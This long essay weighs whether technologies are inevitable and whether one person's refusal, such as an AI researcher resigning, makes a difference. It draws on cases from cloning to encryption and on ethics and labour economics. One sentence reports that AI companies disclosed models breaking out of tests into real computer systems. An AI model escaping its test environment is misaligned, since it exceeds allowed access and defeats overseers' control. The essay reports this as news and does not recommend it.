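People have refrained from human cloning for much longer. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal spending on cloning people, and many countries later made human cloning a crime. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law against producing a cloned baby. Yet in the 29 years since the Dolly announcement, nobody has offered convincing evidence of one.

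Some infertile people may have lost the chance of a genetically related child, but few people seem to want a clone, and the risks would be appalling. The Scottish team got one lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had implanted cloned embryos in 21 monkeys to get two healthy infants. When Barnett and colleagues write that human cloning became feasible about a generation ago, they can only mean that someone could have tried it. The ban on trying also prevents anyone from learning how to do it safely, and the lack of a safe method helps to justify the ban.

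Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. It became far easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes the condemnation that followed in China and abroad, and prominent scientists' call for a moratorium. A third edited child was born the next year. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025) reports that after his release he described the twins as healthy but declined to give details.

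Governments tightened the rules after the breach. According to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*, China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries, found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Not all of these policies are laws, and *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that guidelines and codes of conduct carry no legal penalty. In the United States, Congress has blocked the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application for a clinical trial.

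He Jiankui's experiment shows that one willing scientist can break a rule that almost everyone else accepts. But eight years after his announcement, nobody has credibly reported the birth of a gene-edited baby outside his project. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, and he never received permission. Released AI model weights are harder to contain because anyone can copy them, whereas another scientist would have to repeat He's work and risk the same punishment.

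Companies are now challenging this restraint. Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, describes an appeal by three scientific and industry bodies, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT). In *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), ISCT judged that clinics were unlikely to offer the procedure soon, because it had no good use, little prospect of profit and strong political opposition. Three months later, in *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), ISCT responded to companies that wanted to make the procedure normal. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports on one of them, Origin Genomics in New York, which hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Doctors can already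 help most couples who carry such genes without editing, by testing several embryos and implanting an unaffected one.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would do the reverse. Chemists can already make small mirror-image proteins, promising as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. A mirror-image bacterium might one day produce these proteins cheaply.

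The same resistance could make the bacterium deadly. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and many of the microbes that normally kill bacteria could not attack them. The bacteria could also live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away, and they recommended against building one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe.

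Some of the scientists who asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria had been working towards it themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had held a government grant for research on a mirror cell, and she stopped that work after studying the danger. The group had no power to enforce its request. In 2025 scientists discussed possible limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium.

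Scientists have found it harder to agree on how early to stop work that could lead to a mirror bacterium. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would let researchers make long mirror proteins quickly. That could be valuable in medicine, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu's laboratory in China has been working on the parts of a mirror ribosome for years. Scientists lose little by giving up the bacterium, which is at least ten years away and might never be useful, whereas giving up the ribosome would mean abandoning useful research that some laboratories are already doing. Their two years of agreement about the bacterium are therefore weak evidence that they will agree about the ribosome.

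### American reactors and cheap solar panels

Nuclear power was already working when Americans turned against it. U.S. utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. Local opponents had some early successes, such as stopping a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Later, national campaigns and regulators made reactors slower and more expensive to build. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.

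That figure probably overstates the effect of regulation. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates raised the cost of any project that took ten years to build. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactor orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later attributed most of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision. Only some of that work was done to meet new safety rules.

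Nuclear power in the United States, which some people called finished in 1990, was delayed for a long time but not stopped. Roughly 94 reactors still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity. American utilities stopped building reactors while France and China continued, but a utility in Georgia completed two new ones in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the planned cost. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years to power its data centres.

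AI Impacts describes one way such a delay can sustain itself. The cost of many technologies falls by a constant percentage each time total output doubles. If that percentage is 20, a thousandfold increase in total output cuts the cost by almost 90 per cent. Reactor costs followed a curve like this until about 1970. After that, builders completed fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less about how to build cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further orders.

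Governments sped up the development of solar power by paying for it before it could compete. American space agencies bought the first panels for satellites. Japan subsidised panels on roofs in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity. Chinese manufacturers, with help from their own government, then built very large factories to supply the market. Suppose panels need ten doublings of total output to become competitive. This would take 50 years if private buyers alone doubled it every five years, but only 20 if subsidies made it double every two.

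Learning curves exaggerate what subsidies achieve, because some of the progress came from better materials and from research that would have happened anyway. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. Drago is therefore right to use renewable energy as an example of a technology that people deliberately brought forward. But he says that renewables provide close to half of the world's electricity, when the share in 2024 was about a third, much of it from hydroelectric dams. Public money made solar power cheap decades early, but solar has not yet replaced coal, which the world burned more of in 2024 than ever before.

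### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues list three attempts at control that they consider failures. Catholic monarchs licensed printers and censored books, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon, but the software spread worldwide over the internet.

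The first example is weaker than they suggest, because Protestantism won few followers in Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition policed the book trade, though censorship was only one of the reasons. The British example is much stronger. Parliament restricted exports of textile machinery from the 1770s until 1843, and for much of that time it also banned skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of its spinning machines and sailed for America in 1789. Within about a year he had a mill running in Rhode Island.

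Encryption was even easier to copy. Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. In 1995 his supporters published the program's code as a printed book, which they could export legally, and readers abroad scanned it back into computers. Hardly anyone bought the government's Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode private calls. By 2000 the United States had lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

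In each case the authorities wanted the technology for themselves and tried to control what others did with it. Kings used printing presses, and Britain was proud of its mills. Their failures are good evidence that governments struggle to contain a design that one person can memorize or carry on a disk. They are weaker evidence about whether people can agree not to build something in the first place, since none of these governments was trying to do that.

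### How researchers chose their cases

Grace listed technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had greatly slowed over safety or ethical concerns. The list includes fracking, genetically modified food, and medical research. One example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also argues that economic pressure to develop a technology is often weak even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

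AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test, looking for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Researchers gather candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished studies, all by Jeffrey Heninger, on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. Geoengineering would cool the planet by means such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

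Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled the longest list of such technologies. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes dozens that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled. He says that people in England built no mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas has put the number of candidates at about 160, but many still need analysis, and some will probably turn out not to qualify. He includes the Tokugawa ban on firearms, but Japanese historians reject the familiar account of it. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, though the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation.

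All three projects looked for cases of restraint, so they can show that restraint happens but not how often. Maas points out that ordinary history has the opposite bias, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but never built. Suppose people abandon half of all promising technologies, and historians know about every one that was built but only a fifth of those abandoned. Abandoned technologies would then make up only 17 per cent of the known cases. People may also decide afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked, and leave it out of the count.

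Any current list of refused technologies will include some that are later adopted. Suppose the chance of somebody producing a cloned baby is 2 per cent a year. There would still be a 56 per cent chance of no cloned baby in the 29 years since the announcement of Dolly, even though somebody would almost certainly produce one eventually. Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that one generation without cloning is weak evidence against a pressure of that strength. It is much stronger evidence against a pressure of 10 per cent a year, which would leave only a 5 per cent chance of no cloned baby by now.

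### Substitutes and slow advantages

Barnett and colleagues reply to cases of restraint by arguing that people can forgo a technology if it has a good substitute or if its advantage comes slowly. Most of the cases fit this argument. Americans had coal and gas in place of nuclear power. Parents can have doctors screen embryos instead of editing them, and any national advantage from editing would take generations to appear. Chemists can make small mirror proteins without mirror bacteria. Recombinant DNA had no substitute and offered a quick benefit, and scientists resumed work on it after seven months.

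Medical research has been delayed even when faster research might have saved lives. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet no one ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines. One reason is that the public blames a review board if volunteers die in a trial it approved, but rarely if patients die because it refused one. Strep A also killed people every year while trials of vaccines against it were banned.

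But the patients who would have gained most from these trials were not the ones deciding. It is unclear how much more a vaccine company would have earned by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Barnett and colleagues' reply therefore needs a third condition, that restraint is easier when those who could go ahead would not keep much of the benefit. This strengthens their case about AI, because investors and governments expect to keep a great deal of the benefit.

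Drago argues that the thesis cannot be proved wrong, and notes as evidence that Barnett and colleagues narrowed it. They first said that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but by the end they said this only of technologies with an overwhelming advantage.

A testable version of the inevitability claim might say that no country will forgo a technology for more than 20 years if it would make the country's economy 20 per cent larger within ten years and no substitute would deliver even half that gain. Hardly any past refusal comes close to meeting these conditions, so the claim has survived mainly because it has rarely been tested. The closest case in this section is recombinant DNA, but biologists resumed that work partly because the danger seemed manageable. The case doesn't show what they would have done if the first experiments had made people ill.

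Solar power raises a different problem for the inevitability argument. If people can refuse a technology only when they have a substitute, then whoever creates the substitute makes refusal possible. In the 1970s no country could run mostly on sun and wind, and governments changed that by spending money. The assistive AI that Drago favours might become a substitute for full automation, and he expects its many individual customers to help developers improve it quickly. He warns that the chance may not last, since people who have lost their jobs to machines will have less money to spend on tools. So far, much more money is going into general agents than into assistive AI.

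### Advanced AI compared with these cases

The table gives rough judgements of the conditions in each case. "Visibility" means how easily outsiders could notice that somebody was going ahead.

| Case | Advantage from going ahead | Who could do it | Visibility | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, within years | A small but growing number of laboratories | Moderate | None | Seven-month pause, then rules |
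| Human cloning | Small | Specialised laboratories | Low before a birth | Other fertility treatment | No confirmed birth in 29 years |
| Heritable gene editing | Small at first | Many skilled laboratories and clinics | Low before a birth | Embryo screening | One breach, stricter rules |
| Mirror bacteria | Small and distant | Nobody yet | Moderate | Chemical synthesis | Two years of voluntary restraint |
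| US nuclear power | Moderate, widely spread | Utilities and a few reactor makers | Very high | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Few new reactors for four decades |
| British textile machinery | Large, within years | Any country with a skilled mechanic | Low | Hand spinning, at much higher cost | Ban evaded |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Anyone with a computer | Very low | Weaker encryption | Controls mostly gone by 2000 |
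| Advanced AI | Potentially very large and quick | About ten developers | High for training, low for copies | Human workers and narrower tools | No general limit |

The first and last conditions make restraint on AI difficult. AI already earns its developers money at every stage, whereas mirror bacteria would need years of work before anyone could profit. Maas notes that past restraint often depended on a distant and uncertain payoff, control of the work by one institution, or public dislike of the technology. In 2022 he judged all of these weaker or absent in AI. Public concern has grown since then, but so has the number of people whose careers depend on AI. Human workers are a substitute in the sense that the economy runs on them now, but a company may be unable to keep employing them if a rival automates more cheaply.

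The small number of capable actors and the visibility of their work are more favourable to restraint. Only about ten companies train models at or near the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Nearly all of them prefer chips made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines from ASML. The largest AI data centres use close to a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces, and satellites can photograph them during construction. In this respect AI training resembles nuclear power more than gene editing, which a doctor can do in an ordinary clinic.

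AI Impacts observes, however, that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of their use. Missing a dangerous AI project could also be worse than missing a nuclear plant. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, so a regulator who prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping nine developers out of ten might not be enough.

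Once trained, an AI model resembles encryption. Its weights fit on a few disks, and anyone who obtains them can run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. A rule that prevents a training run is therefore more likely to work than one that tries to recall a model afterwards.

Training is also getting cheaper. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 5.5 million dollars in five years, even if chips did not improve. A university could then afford it, and inspectors watching for giant data centres would not notice it.

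## What one person's career decision changes

An engineer at an AI company can quit her job, though she cannot inspect a rival's data centre or pass a law. Many people in her position doubt that quitting would matter. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

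### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover thinks people who judge actions by their consequences will find this argument very hard to answer, even though a hired killer could use it too.

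Glover separately considers the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anybody, yet the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person does a fraction of it. He thinks voting is different, because a candidate either wins or loses.

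Glover's bean example doesn't rebut the weapons scientist's argument, because his replacement would do the harm anyway. Glover replies that taking or refusing the job has other effects. The scientist could look for useful research instead, which the other candidates might not bother to do. If he refuses on principle, colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and deliberately works slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some influence also builds on itself, as when a small party's votes persuade other people that it could win next time. Glover calls this a spiral, and admits that people can rarely tell where one will begin.

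These effects can also favour taking the job, for example if the scientist has a large family, no other prospects and no influence over his colleagues. Some people would still refuse, on a principle Glover takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: a lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover admires people who live this way, but thinks the principle can mean keeping one's conscience clean while others suffer for it.

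### Small shares and small chances

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a kinder version of the beans example. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand wounded men share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he cannot notice, but together the pints relieve the men's terrible thirst. If unnoticeable effects didn't count, nobody would have a reason to pour. Parfit believes pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. He adds that people who disagree should still judge an act by what the whole group does. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts his conclusion but finds his main arguments for it "highly questionable".

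A replaceable engineer is more like a latecomer whose pint would only make a full cart overflow. Parfit thinks the latecomer has no reason to add it. He also rejects dividing up the credit for what a group achieves. Suppose four people can rescue 100 trapped miners and five are willing to help, but one of the five could save ten other people instead. If she joins the rescue, she can claim a quarter of the hundred lives. But more people survive if she goes elsewhere, because the other four can still save the miners. Her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens when she acts and what would have happened otherwise, is ten lives if she goes elsewhere and none if she joins the rescue.

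Parfit doesn't think this excuses the weapons scientist, though it seems to support him. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit holds that both act wrongly, because together they killed him. Likewise, if every qualified scientist would accept the weapons job, the research would go ahead despite any one refusal, but not if they all refused.

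Other effects happen all at once, and one person has a small chance of causing the whole effect. Suppose cancelling a dangerous model would save 10,000 lives, and the company will cancel it if at least 50 of its 100 key engineers refuse to build it. One engineer's refusal is decisive only if exactly 49 of the other 99 refuse. If each of them has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, this has about an 8 per cent chance of happening, so her refusal saves about 800 lives on average.

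If each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that exactly 49 refuse is less than one in a billion trillion. The expected effect of her decision is then negligible for any realistic number of lives at stake. In practice she would be unsure how her colleagues felt. If she thinks every number of refusals from 0 to 99 is equally likely, she has a 1 per cent chance of being decisive, which is worth 100 lives in expectation. Her decision can therefore have a large expected effect when the result is close or hard to predict, but it has almost none when she has good reason to think the result is settled.

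### MacAskill and the nine lives

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, applied this reasoning to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turns the job down, the charity will hire a slightly worse doctor who will save nine, so Sophie's counterfactual effect is one life a week. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not, and here it is 90 per cent. MacAskill argues that someone in Sophie's position would usually do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away, because whoever would otherwise take the well-paid job would probably give away very little.

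MacAskill extends the argument to some harmful jobs. If Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer and the next candidate would have caused just as much pollution, her choice makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He also discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, who is offered a job making chemical weapons and knows that a keener chemist will take it if he refuses. MacAskill grants that George's deepest commitments give him a strong reason to refuse, but thinks many graduates have no such commitments yet.

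The argument depends on how good the replacement is. If the next doctor would save only four lives a week, Sophie's effect rises from one life a week to six. A selective company hires people because it expects them to be better than the next candidate, so the people it wants most are the least replaceable. MacAskill also acknowledges that someone who takes a high-paying job in order to donate may burn out or gradually adopt colleagues' values. At an AI company, employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe that their work is harmless.

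Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that a worker's replacement also leaves a job that someone else has to fill. If an engineer resigns from an AI company, the company might replace her with a university lecturer, and the university might then leave the lectureship empty. In that case, the engineer's resignation would harm the university more than the company.

### How many jobs disappear when one person leaves

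Economists can estimate how far other workers replace a person who withdraws from a job. Let s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the job rises when pay rises by 1 per cent, and let d be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the number of workers employers want falls with the same pay rise. When one person withdraws, employers have to raise pay slightly to attract others, and at the higher pay they want slightly fewer workers. Total employment therefore falls by d/(s + d) of a worker.

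Suppose ten people leave a field of 1,000, with d = 1 and s = 3. Pay rises by 0.25 per cent, which attracts 7.5 newcomers and leads employers to cut 2.5 jobs, so each departure shrinks the field by a quarter of a worker. If s is only 0.5, pay rises by 0.67 per cent but attracts only 3.3 newcomers, so each departure shrinks the field by 0.67 of a worker.

The figure of a quarter of a worker is an average. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, employers usually ignore a tiny change in pay, but occasionally one more worker is enough to make a firm adjust. The article suggests there would be almost no effect on the number of jobs where an authority fixes the number of places, as with medical training in Britain. It suggests an effect of less than half a job per person in banking, where workers can easily move to other industries, and more than half in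 charities, where people care about the work itself. A very specialised organisation that cannot find enough suitable people may lose almost a whole worker.

Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thinks many technology and finance firms belong in the last group. He says the trading firm Jane Street hires everyone it can find who is good enough, so if one good candidate stays away, it has one fewer employee. A commenter on his post replied that if fewer good people applied, such a firm would eventually lower its standard, and the result would be closer to the ordinary formula. 80,000 Hours, which had popularised the idea of replaceability, gave it less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and suggested asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

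Economists have few good estimates of these elasticities for any single industry, including AI. In the first months after a departure, few outsiders have the right experience, so s is low and the company loses most of a worker. Over several years, more students train for the work and the loss shrinks. Demand may not respond much to pay, which would make d low, because a company that spends far more on computing than on salaries can afford whatever salaries keep its research team at full size. If s = 0.5 and d = 0.25, a departure removes only a third of a worker.

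Even a small effect on a large project can matter. Suppose 10,000 equally productive researchers will need five years to build some system. The delay formula for repeated invention implies that removing one of them adds a little over four hours, or about one hour if each departure removes only a quarter of a worker. That shorter delay would lead to about 45 more deaths if the system would prevent 1,000 deaths a day, or about 45 fewer if it would cause that many. The researcher therefore needs to know whether the system will do good or harm, which is the difficulty Garfinkel raised about someone trying to improve industrialisation in 1750.

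### Scientists who died or lost their posts

Early deaths can show what happens when a field suddenly loses an important person. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active. They compared each scientist's specialities with similar ones whose leading figures had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the area. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more, which offset the collaborators' decline within about five years. Many of these researchers came from other fields, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

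The amount of research therefore recovered, but different people did it and often brought different ideas. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to enter a field while its star and the star's allies dominated it. Their data can't show whether the newcomers made the discoveries that the dead scientists would have made. But if AI research works the same way, a leading researcher affects a field's direction more than its volume of work.

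From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 academics, most of them because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. In a 2012 study, the economist Fabian Waldinger found that scientists who stayed in the affected departments published about as much as before, even when they had lost outstanding colleagues. The dismissals did more harm to doctoral students. In a 2010 study of mathematics departments, Waldinger found that when the quality of professors fell by one standard deviation, a doctoral student became 13 percentage points less likely to publish a dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points less likely to become a full professor.

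The departments took decades to recover from the dismissals, whereas the damage from Allied bombing faded after the war. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger estimated that a department's output fell about four times as much when it lost 10 per cent of its scientists as when it lost 10 per cent of its buildings to bombing.

These findings are compatible with those of Azoulay and colleagues, who studied whole fields. A department can decline for a generation while researchers elsewhere carry on its work. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American patents rose by about 31 per cent in the areas of chemistry that refugees from Germany had worked in. Similarly, an AI researcher who moves to a rival company may badly weaken her old employer while adding to progress somewhere else.

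### What a very large offer measures

Meta's offers to AI researchers in 2025 are evidence that some people are hard to replace. The New York Times reported that the company offered one of them, 24-year-old Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. Meta probably wouldn't have doubled its offer if it could have hired someone almost as good for an ordinary salary.

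But the offer reflects his value to Meta, and a tiny improvement can be worth a lot to a company that spends heavily on computing. If a company spends $50 billion a year on it, a researcher who finds a way to get the same results with 0.5 per cent less computing saves the company $250 million in a year. The field as a whole makes that much progress in less than two days, at the rate of improvement in training methods that Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

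A company may also pay for a new employee's knowledge of its rivals' methods, or to impress investors and other recruits. When it hires from a competitor, part of its gain is the competitor's loss. The offers are therefore good evidence that a few researchers can affect which company leads, but weaker evidence that any of them can affect when a technology arrives. They also provide little evidence about the thousands of engineers who never received one.

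### Three people who left

Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and the company probably lost little of his future work. Leaving freed him to warn people as one of the field's founders. Within a month, he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. It is hard to credit him with much of this, because ChatGPT had already alarmed many people and an open letter calling for a pause had appeared in March. But his fame made his warning unusually prominent. Glover observed that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell might matter a great deal, whereas most people attract much less attention.

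Daniel Kokotajlo, who was far less famous, worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described these agreements in Vox. Within days OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares and began releasing them from the agreements.

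The policy change is the clearest effect of the three resignations, because the policy was specific and OpenAI changed it almost at once. The change depended on Piper's reporting and on documents that other people gave her, as well as on Kokotajlo. His later forecast, *AI 2027*, reached a wide audience. But he had not been training models, so his departure could hardly have slowed OpenAI's progress directly.

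Jacob Coxon spent three years on research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and announced his resignation on X in early September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race, because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Rotblat, by contrast, had agreed to hide his reason for leaving the atomic bomb project.

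Two of Coxon's former colleagues answered him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Coxon's resignation clearly prompted these replies, though Hubinger and Marks might have said the same things at some other time.

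Coxon's effect on politics is less certain. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which years of hearings had failed to do. The day after the posts spread, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced a bill that month, which has not become law. But Sanders had called for regulation before. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, and in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked for ways to slow automated AI development. Coxon may have hastened the bill, but the order of events doesn't show whether Sanders would have introduced it anyway.

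There is no public sign that Coxon's departure slowed anyone's research. Nolan reports that both companies paused some training to investigate the incidents, but did so before Coxon resigned. In the week of his announcement, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

### Staying, or working on safety and policy

Allan Dafoe made the opposite choice and joined DeepMind. Before that, in 2021, he was running the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group he had founded, and informally advising DeepMind's leaders. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined because an adviser is more useful inside the company, where he can see the decisions its leaders face. He thinks that at critical moments in history, a lot has depended on who was present and what ideas they brought.

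Dafoe says GovAI went on to produce even more good work under Ben Garfinkel, so Dafoe's departure seems to have done it little harm. His influence at DeepMind is much harder to judge because outsiders can't see what the company would have done without his advice. An insider can always believe that things would have been worse without her. One safeguard is to write down beforehand which decision she hopes to change and by when, so that she can notice if she has failed.

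An employee who stays also lends the company her work and reputation. Marks wrote that AI developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. This is the weapons scientist's argument, and every company can make it about the others. Still, Hubinger and Marks showed that an employee can stay and criticise in public, at least at Anthropic in 2026. People may have listened to them more closely because they still worked there.

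Safety researchers have a stronger reason to stay than most engineers, because a company may not replace them. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned, and the company disbanded the team. That summer Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the staff working on long-term safety had left. When people resign on grounds of conscience, the company can lose those who would have objected to its next risky decision. But someone whose team has no influence gives up little by leaving. Leike continued similar research at Anthropic.

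If many capable people could do an engineer's job, what she does next will usually change more than her leaving. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, including policy, so one more person adds proportionally more there than in general AI research. If a safety organisation cannot fill its posts, the labour-market reasoning suggests that she will add almost a full worker's labour by joining. But she may lose access to the most capable models, and safety methods can also make AI easier to sell. For example, training on human feedback helped make ChatGPT popular.

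Policy work offers a small chance of a large effect, as in the example of the 100 engineers. An adviser who helps write a rule might affect every company it covers, including those that would have replaced her within a week. That chance can easily be worth a career if legislators are close to a decision or nobody knows how they will vote, but her expertise will probably matter more elsewhere if they have already made up their minds.

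### When AI does more of the research

All of these estimates assume that AI companies need human researchers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. At twice the pace, a company can recover from a setback in half the time, so a researcher's absence that would once have delayed it by a month now delays it by about two weeks, even if the AI can do none of her work.

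The loss is smaller still if the AI can do some of the research. Suppose progress is proportional to H^a × M^(1 − a), where H is the amount of human research, M is the amount of machine research, and a measures how much progress depends on people. If a is 0.8 and a tenth of the staff leave, progress slows by about 8 per cent. If a is 0.2, it slows by only about 2 per cent.

People would keep more influence if they had to do some stage of the work themselves. Suppose AI agents can run any number of experiments, but a person has to check each result before the company relies on it. If the checkers are fully occupied and a tenth of them leave, progress slows by a tenth, however many agents there are. Each departure then reduces research output by more than before, because each person was supervising more machines. A company under pressure could restore its speed by checking less carefully, so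 a resignation might make the work more dangerous without slowing it.

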